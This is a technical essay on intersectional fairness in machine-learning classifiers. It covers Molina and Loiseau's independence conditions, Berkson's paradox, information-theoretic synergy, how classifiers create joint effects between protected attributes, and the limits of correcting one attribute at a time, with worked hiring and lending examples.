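When the attributes are dependent in the pool, a fair firm will usually violate the condition. The lottery in the unbalanced pool violated it because a fair draw preserves any dependence in the pool.

Mutual independence might still matter when the firm does not pass the single-attribute tests, since the proposition is supposed to cover that case as well. With only two outputs, however, it covers very little of it. Let p be the overall invitation rate, and let Δk(ak) be the share of people with value ak among those invited minus their share among those rejected:

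Δk(ak) = P(ak | Ŷ = 1) − P(ak | Ŷ = 0).

If the attributes are independent given the output, the share of an intersection in the pool is

P(a1, a2) = p × P(a1 | Ŷ = 1) × P(a2 | Ŷ = 1) + (1 − p) × P(a1 | Ŷ = 0) × P(a2 | Ŷ = 0).

Each single share is likewise an average, P(ak) = p × P(ak | Ŷ = 1) + (1 − p) × P(ak | Ŷ = 0). Multiplying the two single shares, subtracting the product from P(a1, a2) and collecting terms leaves

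P(a1, a2) − P(a1) × P(a2) = p(1 − p) × Δ1(a1) × Δ2(a2).

For example, suppose the firm invites half the pool, and 70% of those invited are women and 70% are Black, while 30% of those rejected are women and 30% are Black. The right-hand side for Black women is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. If sex and race are independent given the output, Black women must make up 29% of the pool, whereas mutual independence would require 25%.

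Mutual independence makes the left-hand side zero for every pair of values, so one factor on the right must always be zero. If the share of women differs between the people invited and the people rejected, then the share of each race must be the same in both groups. The same argument applies to every pair when there are more than two attributes, so at most one attribute can be related to the output. The sum in Proposition 3.1 then has at most one nonzero term, and the intersectional disparity equals the largest single-attribute disparity. This is the simple guess that the counterexample refuted, and it holds here only because the assumptions rule out almost every classifier in which two attributes matter.

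Geiger and Heckerman (1993) proved a more general version of this fact in *Dependence and Relevance*, for sets of two-valued variables in which every combination of values is possible and for normally distributed variables. They credited the simplest case to Dawid (1979) and Pearl (1988).

The firm with invitation rates of 72%, 48%, 48% and 32% avoids the problem because gender and race are independent only among the people it invites. Of the 800 people it rejects, 60% are women and 60% are Black, so independence would make 36% of them Black women, but the actual figure is 34% (272 people). Molina and Loiseau test their methods on census data with a binary classifier, where the sum over all outputs can only be approximate once two attributes matter.

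A classifier with three outputs can avoid the restriction. Suppose the firm invites a third of its applicants, puts a third on a waiting list and rejects a third. Women make up 70%, 30% and 50% of these groups, and Black people 70%, 70% and 10%. If gender and race are independent given the output, 1,200 applicants divide as follows.

| | Invited | Waiting list | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
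| Black women | 196 | 84 | 20 | 300 |
| White women | 84 | 36 | 180 | 300 |
| Black men | 84 | 196 | 20 | 300 |
| White men | 36 | 84 | 180 | 300 |

All four intersections have 300 people, so sex and race are independent in the pool, yet both are clearly related to the output. Women and Black people each make up 50% of the pool. Women's share is 20 points higher than that among the people invited and 20 points lower on the waiting list, while Black people's share is 20 points higher in both groups. Multiplying the two differences gives +0.04 for the invited group and −0.04 for the waiting list, which cancel. The rejected group adds nothing because exactly half of it are women. With only two outputs, the products could not have opposite signs, so they could not cancel.

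The firm invites women at 7/3 times the rate of men, and Black applicants at 7/3 times the rate of white applicants. The formula in Proposition 3.1 predicts that it invites Black women at 49/9 times the rate of white men, or about 5.4, which matches the actual ratio of 196/36. For rejections, the rates by sex are equal and the rates by race differ by a factor of nine. The intersectional disparity over all outputs is therefore ln 9, or about 2.20, which is less than the sum of the largest disparities for sex and race, 3.04.

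Statisticians have known about such tables since at least 1963. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014), in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*, reproduce one by Birch with only 28 people. Two binary variables are independent overall and at each of three levels of a third variable, yet both are related to that third variable. Geiger and Heckerman give a more extreme case, in which the third variable has four levels and records the results of two separate coin tosses. The hiring equivalent would be a firm that sorts applicants into four categories, one for each combination of sex and race, which would satisfy both of the proposition's assumptions while treating every combination differently.

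### Berkson's paradox

The dependence that appears among the people a firm invites is an example of Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated causes become related when we look only at cases where their common effect occurred. In Joseph Berkson's 1946 example, the causes are diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder, and the effect is admission to hospital. The two diseases may be related among hospital patients even if they are unrelated in the population.

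Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, retell a simpler example. Some guests at a party later have a fever, either because they ate bad sandwiches or because they already had flu. Having flu is independent of eating the sandwiches. But a guest with a fever who ate no sandwiches must have had flu, so among the guests with a fever the two causes are negatively associated. The fever is a "collider", a variable that two others both affect. In an audit, the classifier's output is the collider, and the protected attributes correspond to the sandwiches and the flu.

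Nguyen and her co-authors work out exactly how much dependence appears. Let r11 be the invitation rate for Black women, r10 for white women, r01 for Black men and r00 for white men, with r the overall rate, p1 the share of women in the pool and p2 the share of Black people. If sex and race are independent in the pool, the share of Black women among the people invited differs from the product of the two single shares by

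[p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2) / r²] × (r11 r00 − r10 r01).

In Molina and Loiseau's counterexample, the fraction is 1/4 and the bracket is 1/16 − 9/16 = −1/2, so the difference is −1/8 among the people invited. The same calculation gives +1/8 among the people rejected.

The formula gives zero when r11 r00 = r10 r01. The attributes then have no interaction on a multiplicative scale, meaning that being a woman multiplies the invitation rate by the same factor for Black and white applicants. The firm that invites 72%, 48%, 48% and 32% meets this condition, since 0.72 × 0.32 = 0.48 × 0.48. An additive rule does not. If a firm invites 70% of white men and subtracts 20 percentage points for being a woman and 20 for being Black, it invites 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 30% of Black women. Sex and race do not interact on an additive scale here, but 0.3 × 0.7 is less than 0.5 × 0.5, so they are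 dependent among the people invited. They are also dependent among the people rejected, because the rejection rates are the same four numbers in reverse order.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that if each attribute lowers the invitation rate whatever the value of the other, the two attributes must be negatively dependent given at least one of the two outputs. If one attribute always lowers the rate and the other always raises it, they must be positively dependent given at least one output. So a yes-or-no classifier that consistently favours people based on each of two independent attributes can't keep those attributes independent for both outputs, which fits the calculation with Δ1 and Δ2.

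When the attributes are already dependent in the pool, odds ratios are the more convenient measure. Here the odds ratio is the number of Black women times the number of white men, divided by the number of white women times the number of Black men, and it equals 1 if sex and race are independent. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, write the logarithm of the selection probability as

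ln P(selected | X, Y) = δ0 + δ1X + δ2Y + δ3XY,

where X and Y are the two causes (Y is not the label here). For a binary Y, selecting people multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y by exp(δ3), whatever it was before. The separate effects δ1 and δ2 make no difference to it. Epidemiologists had recognized the link to interaction since the 1970s, and Gkatzionis and colleagues extend it to counts and continuous measurements. In the counterexample, exp(δ3) is (1/4 × 1/4)/(3/4 × 3/4), so the odds ratio falls from 1 in the pool to 1/9 among the people invited.

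In the party example, bad sandwiches cause fever whether or not a guest has flu, so you would expect some dependence between flu and bad sandwiches among the guests with a fever from the two separate effects alone. But in the counterexample, neither sex nor race has any overall relation to the invitation, and the dependence comes entirely from their interaction.

Epidemiologists usually regard this dependence as a nuisance, because they want to know how two diseases are related in the population but can study only the patients they see. An auditor can use it as evidence about the classifier. If she knows the mix of the pool, she needs only a list of the people invited to compare how the firm treats the intersections. Black women and White women are each 1/4 of the pool, but Black women are 1/8 of the people invited and White women are 3/8, so the firm invites Black women at half its overall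 rate and White women at one and a half times that rate.

### Total correlation and synergy

One equation from information theory covers all of these cases. The entropy H(V) of a variable V measures how uncertain we are about its value. It is the average of log2(1/P(v)) over the values v, in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(V | W) is the average entropy left in V after we learn W, and the mutual information I(V; W) = H(V) − H(V | W) is the average reduction in uncertainty about V from learning W.

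To measure dependence among several attributes at once, Molina and Loiseau use total correlation, which Satosi Watanabe described in 1960:

C(A) = H(A1) + … + H(Ad) − H(A).

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the attributes are mutually independent. The version given the output, C(A | Ŷ), has the same form with H(Ak | Ŷ) and H(A | Ŷ) in place of H(Ak) and H(A), and it is zero exactly when the attributes are independent given the output. Subtracting one from the other and grouping the terms gives

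C(A) − C(A | Ŷ) = [H(A1) − H(A1 | Ŷ)] + … + [H(Ad) − H(Ad | Ŷ)] − [H(A) − H(A | Ŷ)].

Every bracket is a mutual information, so we can rearrange this as

I(A; Ŷ) = I(A1; Ŷ) + … + I(Ad; Ŷ) + C(A | Ŷ) − C(A).

Monnier and colleagues use the left-hand side to measure unfairness across intersections. Single-attribute tests can detect only the terms I(A1; Ŷ) to I(Ad; Ŷ). The rest is the dependence among the attributes given the output, minus the dependence already in the pool. The terms for the classifiers discussed so far are as follows, in bits.

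| | Single attributes, added up | Dependence given the output | Dependence in the pool | Total, I(A; Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample (rates of 3/4 and 1/4) | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery in the unbalanced pool | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Every woman and no man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Invited, waiting list or rejected | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

In the counterexample, the attributes have a joint entropy of 2 bits in the pool. Among the people who received each output, the four intersections have shares of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which give an entropy of about 1.81 bits. The entire difference of 0.19 bits is C(A | Ŷ). The attributes in the lottery are more dependent given the output than those in the counterexample, but the lottery is fair because they are equally dependent in its pool.

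Mutual information is an average over people, so it can be tiny even when a small group fares very badly. For the firm that invites only 7.6% of applicants with both a disability and a minority religion, I(A; Ŷ) is about 0.005 bits, a fortieth of its value in the counterexample. Yet the firm's intersectional disparity is larger (1.75 against 1.10).

Information theorists have a name for what two variables reveal only in combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two variables carry about a third into four parts, none of which can be negative. For sex, race and an invitation, the parts are:

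- redundant information, which either attribute provides;
- unique information that only sex provides;
- unique information that only race provides;
- synergy, which is available only to someone who knows both.

The information from sex alone, I(A1; Ŷ), is the redundant part plus sex's unique part, and the same holds for race. Subtracting both quantities from the total cancels the unique parts and leaves synergy minus redundancy. By the equation above, this equals C(A | Ŷ) − C(A).

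*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts that before 2010 researchers measured only this difference, and took its sign to mean that a system had either redundancy or synergy. A system with equal amounts of both would then appear to have neither. A classifier that passes the single-attribute tests avoids this problem, because each attribute alone provides no information. The redundant and unique parts must therefore be zero, and any remaining information is synergy. This includes all 0.19 bits in the counterexample and the 1 bit for exclusive-or.

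*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) uses exclusive-or in the opposite direction, to describe how two features can together reveal a protected attribute that neither reveals alone. One feature is random noise, and the other is the exclusive-or of the attribute with that noise.

Varley and Kaminski (2022), in *Untangling Synergistic Effects of Intersecting Social Identities with Partial Information Decomposition*, looked for synergy in real income data. They used US census surveys from 2011 to 2020 to measure how much a full-time worker's race and sex reveal about which of four income bands the worker is in. The total was small, 0.057 bits. On average, 51% of it was synergistic, 42% was redundant and 7% was unique to race or to sex. Theorists still disagree about how to calculate these parts, but a second method gave a similar pattern.

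They also found that race and sex together always revealed more about income than the sum of what each revealed alone. Together they could not have revealed less than that sum, because the data had been resampled to include equal numbers of Black women, white women, Black men and white men, which makes C(A) zero. The excess over the sum is then the total correlation given income, which is never negative. Here the excess is only about 0.005 bits (51% minus 42%, or 9%, of 0.057 bits). So most of what race and sex jointly reveal about income also shows up when we add their separate contributions, even though the decomposition classifies half of it as synergy.

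### Theorem 3.2 and its distance term

Exact independence is too much to expect, so Molina and Loiseau also prove a bound that holds for any classifier and any pool, using a weaker standard of fairness that allows some exceptions. They draw an output at random, in proportion to how often the classifier gives it, and then draw two people at random from those who received it. U is the absolute log-ratio between the rates at which the two people's intersections receive that output. A classifier is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if U exceeds ε with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.1, for example, U must be no more than ε in at least 90% of these comparisons.

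Theorem 3.2 gives a value of ε that works for any δ above zero:

ε = 2√2 × s*/√δ + the sum from Proposition 3.1.

The term s* measures how far the attributes are from satisfying both independence assumptions. To calculate it, take each person's intersection and divide its actual share of the pool by the share it would have under mutual independence. The logarithm of this ratio varies from person to person, with a standard deviation σ. Then do the same among people who received the same output, and call that standard deviation σy. The distance is

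s* = (σ^(2/3) + σy^(2/3))^(3/2).

It is zero only if both are zero, which requires the attributes to be independent in the pool and also independent given the output. The bound then becomes the formula in Proposition 3.1.

The proof follows the same steps as before but replaces each exact factorisation with an approximate one. The probability that a variable is at least t away from its mean is at most its variance divided by t² (Chebyshev's inequality). Applying this inequality to the two logarithms shows that, with high probability, an intersection's rate is close to a fixed multiple of the product of single-attribute factors. The fixed multiple cancels when we compare two intersections, and the errors add up to the first term of the bound. The exponents in s* come from dividing the permitted error between the two logarithms to make the bound as small as possible.

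The bound is loose in the counterexample. Sex and race are independent in the pool, so σ is zero. For three-quarters of people, their intersection's share among recipients of their output is 1.5 times what independence would give, and for the other quarter it is half what independence would give. This makes σy, and therefore s*, about 0.48. The single-attribute disparities are zero, so with δ = 0.1 the bound is 2√2 × 0.48/√0.1, or about 4.25. This guarantees that in 90% of comparisons one intersection's rate is no more than about 70 times the other's, but no rate is actually more than three times another. Even at δ = 1, which allows every comparison to be an exception, the formula gives 1.35, above the true maximum of 1.10.

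The bound is loose partly because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance, so it has to allow for the worst distribution with that variance. The proof also adds up the probabilities of several failures as if they never overlapped, and it assumes that the errors for both intersections are at their limits in opposite directions. At δ = 0.1, these steps together multiply s* by almost nine. A second version of the theorem uses the fact that no rate can exceed 1, which lowers the bound for the counterexample to about 2.69. Molina and Loiseau say that other inequalities often give tighter results but require quantities that are harder to estimate. They concede that their bounds "are not very effective" and value them mainly for showing how independence connects the two kinds of disparity.

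A tighter bound would still allow the standard's exceptions. In the pool with a disability and a minority religion, only about 2% of the random comparisons involve anyone with both attributes. Every other comparison has a log-ratio below 0.1, so the firm is (0.1, 0.02)-probably intersectionally fair despite its intersectional disparity of 1.75. Molina and Loiseau defend the exceptions by arguing that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent, and that a company may be able to compensate so few people directly. People with both attributes make up 1% of this firm's applicants, and the firm could reject all of them and still meet the standard at δ = 0.1.

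## How a classifier makes independent attributes act jointly

In the counterexample, sex and race are independent among the applicants but dependent among the people the firm invites, so the classifier must create the dependence. Molina and Loiseau trace it to the features X that the classifier uses to make decisions. X can carry information about several protected attributes, so the attributes can interact through the classifier even if they are unrelated in the applicant pool. One unusual feature is enough to cause this, as is a flexible model with ordinary proxies, a cutoff on a simple score, or an attempt to make the classifier fair.

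### A feature that tracks a combination

Suppose the application form yields a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for three-quarters of white women and Black men, but for only a quarter of Black women and white men. With 400 applicants in each intersection, as before, these rates average to one half for each sex and each race. The feature is unrelated to sex and race taken separately, yet a firm that invites everyone with a "yes" reproduces the counterexample exactly.

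Suppose the firm tries to prevent discrimination by deleting sex and race from its data, along with every feature that correlates with either. This feature stays because it correlates with neither. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) gives redlining as a well-known example of a proxy that remains after ethnicity is removed, because location can stand in for ethnicity. But a firm that compares its features with ethnicity one by one will notice location. It will notice this feature only if it checks whether the feature helps to predict a combination of sex and race. Someone who sees only the "yes" or "no" can guess correctly 75% of the time, instead of 50%, whether an applicant is in the half of the pool made up of white women and Black men.

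Few real features are so balanced. Suppose a fifth of Black women list a Black women's professional association on their CV and nobody else does. Then 10% of women and no men have this feature, and 10% of Black applicants and no white applicants have it, so the firm would detect the difference by checking either gender or race. A feature passes both checks only if the differences between its rates in the four intersections cancel out when averaged by gender and by race.

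Cancellation is more plausible when a model constructs its own features and its developers remove information about one protected attribute at a time. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies models that learn features from images without using the label, and compares two ways to remove information about whether a face is male and whether it is young. One matches the distribution of the features between the sexes and, as a separate objective, between the age groups. The other matches it across all four combinations of sex and age. The paper points out that separate matching can leave information about the combination in the features, and that no choice of weights for the two objectives guarantees its removal. If separate matching succeeds, any remaining information about sex and age must be about their combination, because training has removed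 the information about each attribute alone.

### Two ordinary proxies and a flexible model

A classifier can produce the same pattern without any odd feature. Suppose feature X1 agrees with an applicant's sex 90% of the time, feature X2 agrees with the applicant's race 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. X1 equals 1 when it indicates "woman", X2 equals 1 when it indicates "Black", and each is 0 otherwise. The model invites an applicant if exactly one of the two features equals 1.

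The firm invites a white woman or a Black man when both proxies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It invites a Black woman or a white man when exactly one proxy is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If each intersection is a quarter of the pool, the firm invites half of each group (women, men, Black applicants and white applicants), so the single-attribute disparities are zero. The intersectional disparity is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.52, which is larger than in the original counterexample.

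The gap between the two invitation rates shrinks quickly as the proxies get less accurate. If the proxies match their attributes with probabilities q1 and q2, the gap is (2q1 − 1) × (2q2 − 1), which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the 90% proxies here. With proxies that are right 75% of the time, the rates are 62.5% and 37.5%, which still fails the 80% rule by a wide margin. At 60% they are 52% and 48%, and the firm would pass. A large gap therefore requires good proxies for both attributes, and good proxies are easy to detect. Each of the 90% proxies has a correlation of 0.8 with its attribute, so a firm that deleted correlated features would delete both.

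The model also has to be flexible enough to invite only people with exactly one of X1 and X2. A model that adds up points for X1 and X2 and invites everyone who reaches some cutoff above zero can't do this. If the points for X1 alone reach the cutoff, and the points for X2 alone do too, then the points for both together must also reach it. A decision tree can do it, because it can split on X1 and then use X2 in opposite directions on the two branches. A neural network can do it too.

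A model flexible enough to represent such a rule will learn it only if the rule helps predict the label in the training data. That could happen if the label recorded who had been promoted, and managers had mostly promoted white women in the front office and Black men in the warehouse. A model trained on both sites together would then learn to predict promotion from the combination of proxies, since neither proxy predicts it alone.

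### A cutoff on an additive score

Most hiring scores are less exotic than this, and many simply add up points. But a firm has to turn the score into a decision, and the cutoff can create an interaction that the score doesn't have. Let the score be

S = 0.3 × A1 + 0.3 × A2 + U,

where A1 is 1 for men and A2 is 1 for white applicants (the reverse of the earlier coding, so that the points go to the favoured groups). The 0.3 points may come from proxies. U stands for everything else in the application, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the applicant's sex or race. Being a man adds 0.3 to the score for Black and white applicants alike, so there is no interaction in the score.

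With a cutoff of 1.0, a Black woman needs U to be at least 1.0, which has probability zero. A white woman or a Black man needs at least 0.7, which has probability 0.3, and a white man needs at least 0.4, which has probability 0.6. The last column of the table is the gap between white and Black men minus the gap between white and Black women.

| Cutoff | Black women | White women | Black men | White men | Interaction (points) |
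|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | −30 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | +30 |

At a cutoff of 1.0 the invitation rates are purely additive. If the firm has fewer interview slots and raises the cutoff to 1.3, only white men can reach it. Being a man now makes no difference to a Black applicant and 30 points' difference to a white applicant, although nobody has changed the score. Any cutoff between 0.6 and 1.0 gives additive rates, because none of the four groups has then hit a limit of 0% or 100%. Outside that range at least one group has, and the separate effects stop adding up. (As with any additive rule of this kind, sex and race are still dependent among the people invited.)

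This kind of score can't reproduce the counterexample, however. Extra points never lower anyone's chance of an invitation, so men do at least as well as women within each race. If sex and race are independent in the pool, two gaps that both favor men can't cancel in the overall comparison. At a cutoff of 1.3, for instance, the firm invites 15% of men and no women, and an auditor who tests only sex will detect the disparity.

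But testing sex and race separately can understate the problem enough for the firm to pass. At a cutoff of 0.3, with equal numbers in each intersection, the firm invites 85% of women and 100% of men. The ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the 80% rule on sex, and the ratio for race is the same. But Black women are invited at only 0.70 times the rate of any other group, which fails the rule. An employer with a low cutoff for interviews could easily produce this result with a simple scoring rule and no intention of singling out Black women.

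### The most accurate classifier under separate constraints

A developer whose classifier fails the single-attribute tests may retrain it to be as accurate as possible while satisfying demographic parity on each attribute. An example by Yang and colleagues illustrates how this can make the attributes act jointly. It has three independent binary attributes, each of which half the applicants have. Half the applicants would do the job well (Y = 1), and among those people 60% have each attribute. The attributes are also independent of each other among the people with Y = 1, so the calculation from Bayes' rule applies with the label in place of the output. Having an attribute multiplies the chance that an applicant would do the job well by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and lacking it multiplies the chance by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The label rates are therefore

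- 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.864 for people with all three attributes;
- 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.576 for people with two;
- 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 for people with one;
- 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256 for people with none.

Yang and colleagues measure error as the absolute gap between the invitation rate and the label rate in each intersection, averaged across intersections. This is the smallest possible share of wrong decisions for a firm that knows everyone's label but has to meet those invitation rates. The best predictor that satisfies intersectional parity invites 38.4% of every intersection and has an error of 0.148. The best predictor that satisfies parity only on each attribute separately has an error of 0.100, but it invites 46.4% of people with all three attributes, 57.6% of those with two, 38.4% of those with one and 65.6% of those with none.

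The middle two rates match the labels exactly, but the rates at the two extremes are swapped. People with all three attributes are the most likely to do the job well and people with none are the least likely, yet the predictor invites a larger share of the people with none.

Suppose a firm has 8,000 applicants, with 1,000 in each of the eight intersections of three attributes, and starts by inviting exactly the people who would do the job well. It invites 2,400 of the 4,000 people who have the first attribute and 1,600 of the 4,000 who lack it, a gap of 800 invitations. The other two attributes have the same gap, so the gaps total 2,400. Withdrawing an invitation from someone with all three attributes shrinks every gap by one, which reduces the total by three. Withdrawing one from someone with only two attributes shrinks two gaps but widens the third, which reduces the total by only one.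 An extra invitation reduces the total by three if it goes to someone with none of the attributes, and by less if it goes to anyone else. Since no changed decision can reduce the total by more than three, the firm has to make at least 800 wrong decisions to close the gaps. It can keep to 800 only if every wrong decision affects someone with all three attributes or none.

Yang and colleagues' predictor takes 400 invitations from the first group and gives 400 to the second, but the argument doesn't require an even split. The firm could take all 800 from people with all three attributes and give no extra invitations to anyone else. It would then invite 40% of the people with each attribute and 40% of those without it, which would satisfy the separate constraints with the same error of 0.100.

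| Attributes | Label rate | Separate parity, even split | Separate parity, one-sided | Intersectional parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4% | 46.4% | 6.4% | 38.4% |
| Two | 57.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| One | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 25.6% | 65.6% | 25.6% | 38.4% |
| Error | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| Intersectional disparity | 1.70 | 0.58 | 2.20 | 0 |

With the even split, the constraints reduce the intersectional disparity from 1.70 to 0.58 but reverse its direction. With the one-sided split, they raise it to 2.20, and the firm turns away most of its best applicants. The two splits are equally accurate and both satisfy the separate constraints, so a training procedure that optimizes only for accuracy under those constraints could produce either. It would tend to avoid intersectional parity, which adds another 48 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants.

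Testing pairs of attributes wouldn't help much with the even split. For any two attributes, the invitation rate is 52% for people who have both or neither and 48% for people who have exactly one. Every pair passes the 80% rule comfortably, but the largest ratio between intersections of all three attributes is 65.6 to 38.4, which fails it.

The same mechanism operates outside this example. Yang and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier under separate constraints on each attribute can apply a different rule to each intersection, even though no constraint applies to intersections. For a yes-or-no decision, their method compares the probability that Y = 1 with a cutoff of one half plus a correction for each group the person belongs to. In the example, each correction is one sixth, added for an attribute the person has and subtracted for one they lack. The cutoff is 1/3 for people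 with one attribute and 2/3 for people with two, which changes no decisions when the firm knows the labels. But it rises to 1 for people with all three, so even a certain success is borderline, and falls to 0 for people with none.

Real classifiers decide without the labels, and many also without the attributes, so they can't shift decisions between intersections this precisely. The example shows what kind of classifier the constraints favor, but not how often a developer will end up with one.

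Yang and colleagues describe the attributes as independent given Y, but this can be true only among people with Y = 1. Of the 4,000 people with Y = 1, 864 have all three attributes, which is 21.6%, or 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. Of the 4,000 people with Y = 0, 40% have each attribute, so independence would require 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, to have all three. That is 256 people, but only 136 have all three. The restriction on yes-or-no outputs also applies to yes-or-no labels. The rates and errors above still hold because they assume independence only among people with Y = 1.

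### Side effects of correcting one attribute

Developers often correct a classifier for one attribute and leave the others alone. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that reads chest X-rays, trained with a penalty for unequal performance between men and women. The gap between the sexes narrowed most for diagnoses of lung consolidation, but the gap by age widened for the same diagnosis. The researchers attribute this to the way a network places similar images close together in its internal features. Moving the decision boundary to help one sex can therefore flip the decisions for a whole cluster of images, and the people in a cluster may also share an age or a skin tone.

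Such side effects are common but not universal. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) tested a text-to-image model with prompts for 26 occupations. It corrected one kind of bias at a time and measured how diverse the pictures were on the other attributes. Diversity on another attribute fell in 29.4% of cases, though some of these falls may be noise, since the count includes even very small ones. On tables of personal data, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that five methods worsened bias on the attribute they ignored by no more than 5%, while two others, Fair-SMOTE and Fair-Generate, worsened it more. Two of the five are versions of the paper's own method.

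*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) found that correcting one attribute harmed fairness on another less often when the two were more positively correlated. This is probably because a correction that helps one disadvantaged group then also reaches many members of the other. Developers can't rely on this effect when the attributes are independent.

Correlation between attributes can also make unfairness worse. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the term "debiasing paradox" for corrections on one attribute that hurt people who are already marginalized. Its example is gender and caring for children, both of which can lower pay. As an invented illustration, suppose carers earn 80 and everyone else earns 100, and that 75% of women and 25% of men are carers. Women then earn 85 on average and men 95. If an employer raises every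 woman's pay by 10, the averages match, but women who are not carers earn 110 while men who are carers still earn 80. The largest gap between intersectional groups has grown from 20 to 30. This version of the paradox depends on the correlation between gender and caring, because without it there would have been no gender gap to correct.

Most of these measurements compare the other attributes one at a time, so they would miss an exclusive-or pattern. In its own experiment with several attributes, *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports gaps for each attribute separately and acknowledges that these don't measure fairness across intersections.

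Lee and colleagues looked at intersections using the COMPAS data on whether defendants in the US reoffend. They trained one model with a penalty for any dependence between its predictions and a two-way split of ethnicity (Caucasian or not). The gap between those two groups narrowed, but gaps remained between men and women, among the finer ethnic groups, and across combinations of gender and ethnicity. A penalty on all the attributes jointly brought the average predictions for the combinations close together but made the model somewhat less accurate. This is good evidence that correcting one disparity can leave others in place. It doesn't show what would happen with separate penalties on both gender and ethnicity, which is the case the counterexample concerns.

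*Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a similar failure in software that warns colleges which students may fall behind. Six corrections that each adjusted for one attribute at a time failed to serve students whose gender the data listed as "unknown". In most methods, more than 93% of the male and female students with a positive label received a positive prediction. One method raised this rate to 100% for unknown-gender students, but only by predicting success for nearly everybody. Another raised it from 66.7% to 72.2% while reclassifying a third of all students. Those rates match 12 and 13 students out of 18, so the group may be very small. The paper treats the result as a failure to deal with intersections, but "unknown" is a value of one attribute, so a test of gender alone would detect the disparity if it included all three categories.

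Developers can try several corrections at once. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) built a toolkit of twelve corrections and measured the results for intersections as well as single attributes. On synthetic patient data with a known bias planted in it, the correction matched to that bias generally reduced it, and combinations reduced it further on average. On a real task, predicting strokes within two years among patients with an irregular heartbeat, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others did nothing or made things worse. The effects didn't simply add up, so testing each correction alone was a poor guide to their combined effect.

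The most reassuring results come from *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), which applied seven methods to tasks with two protected attributes and tracked all four intersections. The methods generally raised the rate of favourable decisions for the two least privileged intersections, lowered it for the most privileged one, and had mixed effects on the fourth. But all seven methods could take both attributes into account, and the study counted the tasks in which a group's rate rose or fell significantly. These counts don't show whether a correction overshoots. In the example of Yang and colleagues, the even split also lowers the top group's rate and raises the bottom group's, but it reverses their order.

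## Whether conditioning on the true label changes the verdict

Every disparity so far has been a difference in how often a firm invites people, regardless of how well they would do the job. Many researchers think an audit should compare only people with the same true label, so that a firm passes if it invites exactly the good workers, even if some groups have more of them. This changes which classifiers pass, but it doesn't make single-attribute tests any safer, because unequal error rates can cancel out in the same way as unequal invitation rates.

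### The case for using the label

Hardt and colleagues compared several lending rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. The label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. With a single cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying for a loan than white people who would not default. With separate cutoffs that gave every racial group the same approval rate, the situation was reversed. Equal opportunity removes this gap by definition, and it also cost the lender less. Hardt and colleagues calculated that it would earn 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 69.8% under demographic parity. (The figures assume that a loan to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid.)

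They also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to collect better data. A lender that predicts badly for a small group could otherwise refuse most of its members, but equal opportunity requires it to approve reliable borrowers from that group as often as from any other. The lender therefore bears the cost of its poor predictions.

The two standards usually conflict. Call the share of people with Y = 1 who get the output 1 the true-positive rate, and the share of people with Y = 0 who get it the false-positive rate. Then in any group

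output rate = label rate × true-positive rate + (1 − label rate) × false-positive rate,

where the label rate is the share of the group with Y = 1. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* applies this to an invented bank, where 33% of older mortgage applicants and 10% of younger ones would repay on time. If the bank shortlists 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, whatever their age, it shortlists 43% of the older applicants and 34% of the younger ones. It could instead shortlist 30% of each group and keep both true-positive rates at 70%, but the false-positive rate would then be 10% for older applicants and about 26% for younger ones. When label rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both standards only if it gives good and bad applicants the same chance, which makes it useless.

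*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* raises a related objection to output rates. The rates can differ between men and women entirely because of a legitimate feature such as education, and correcting that difference may make the classifier less useful.

### What the label records

This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) gives two examples where they often aren't. Police patrol and arrest more in poorer neighborhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. Medical records miss illnesses in people who get worse care. A model trained on such labels learns their bias.

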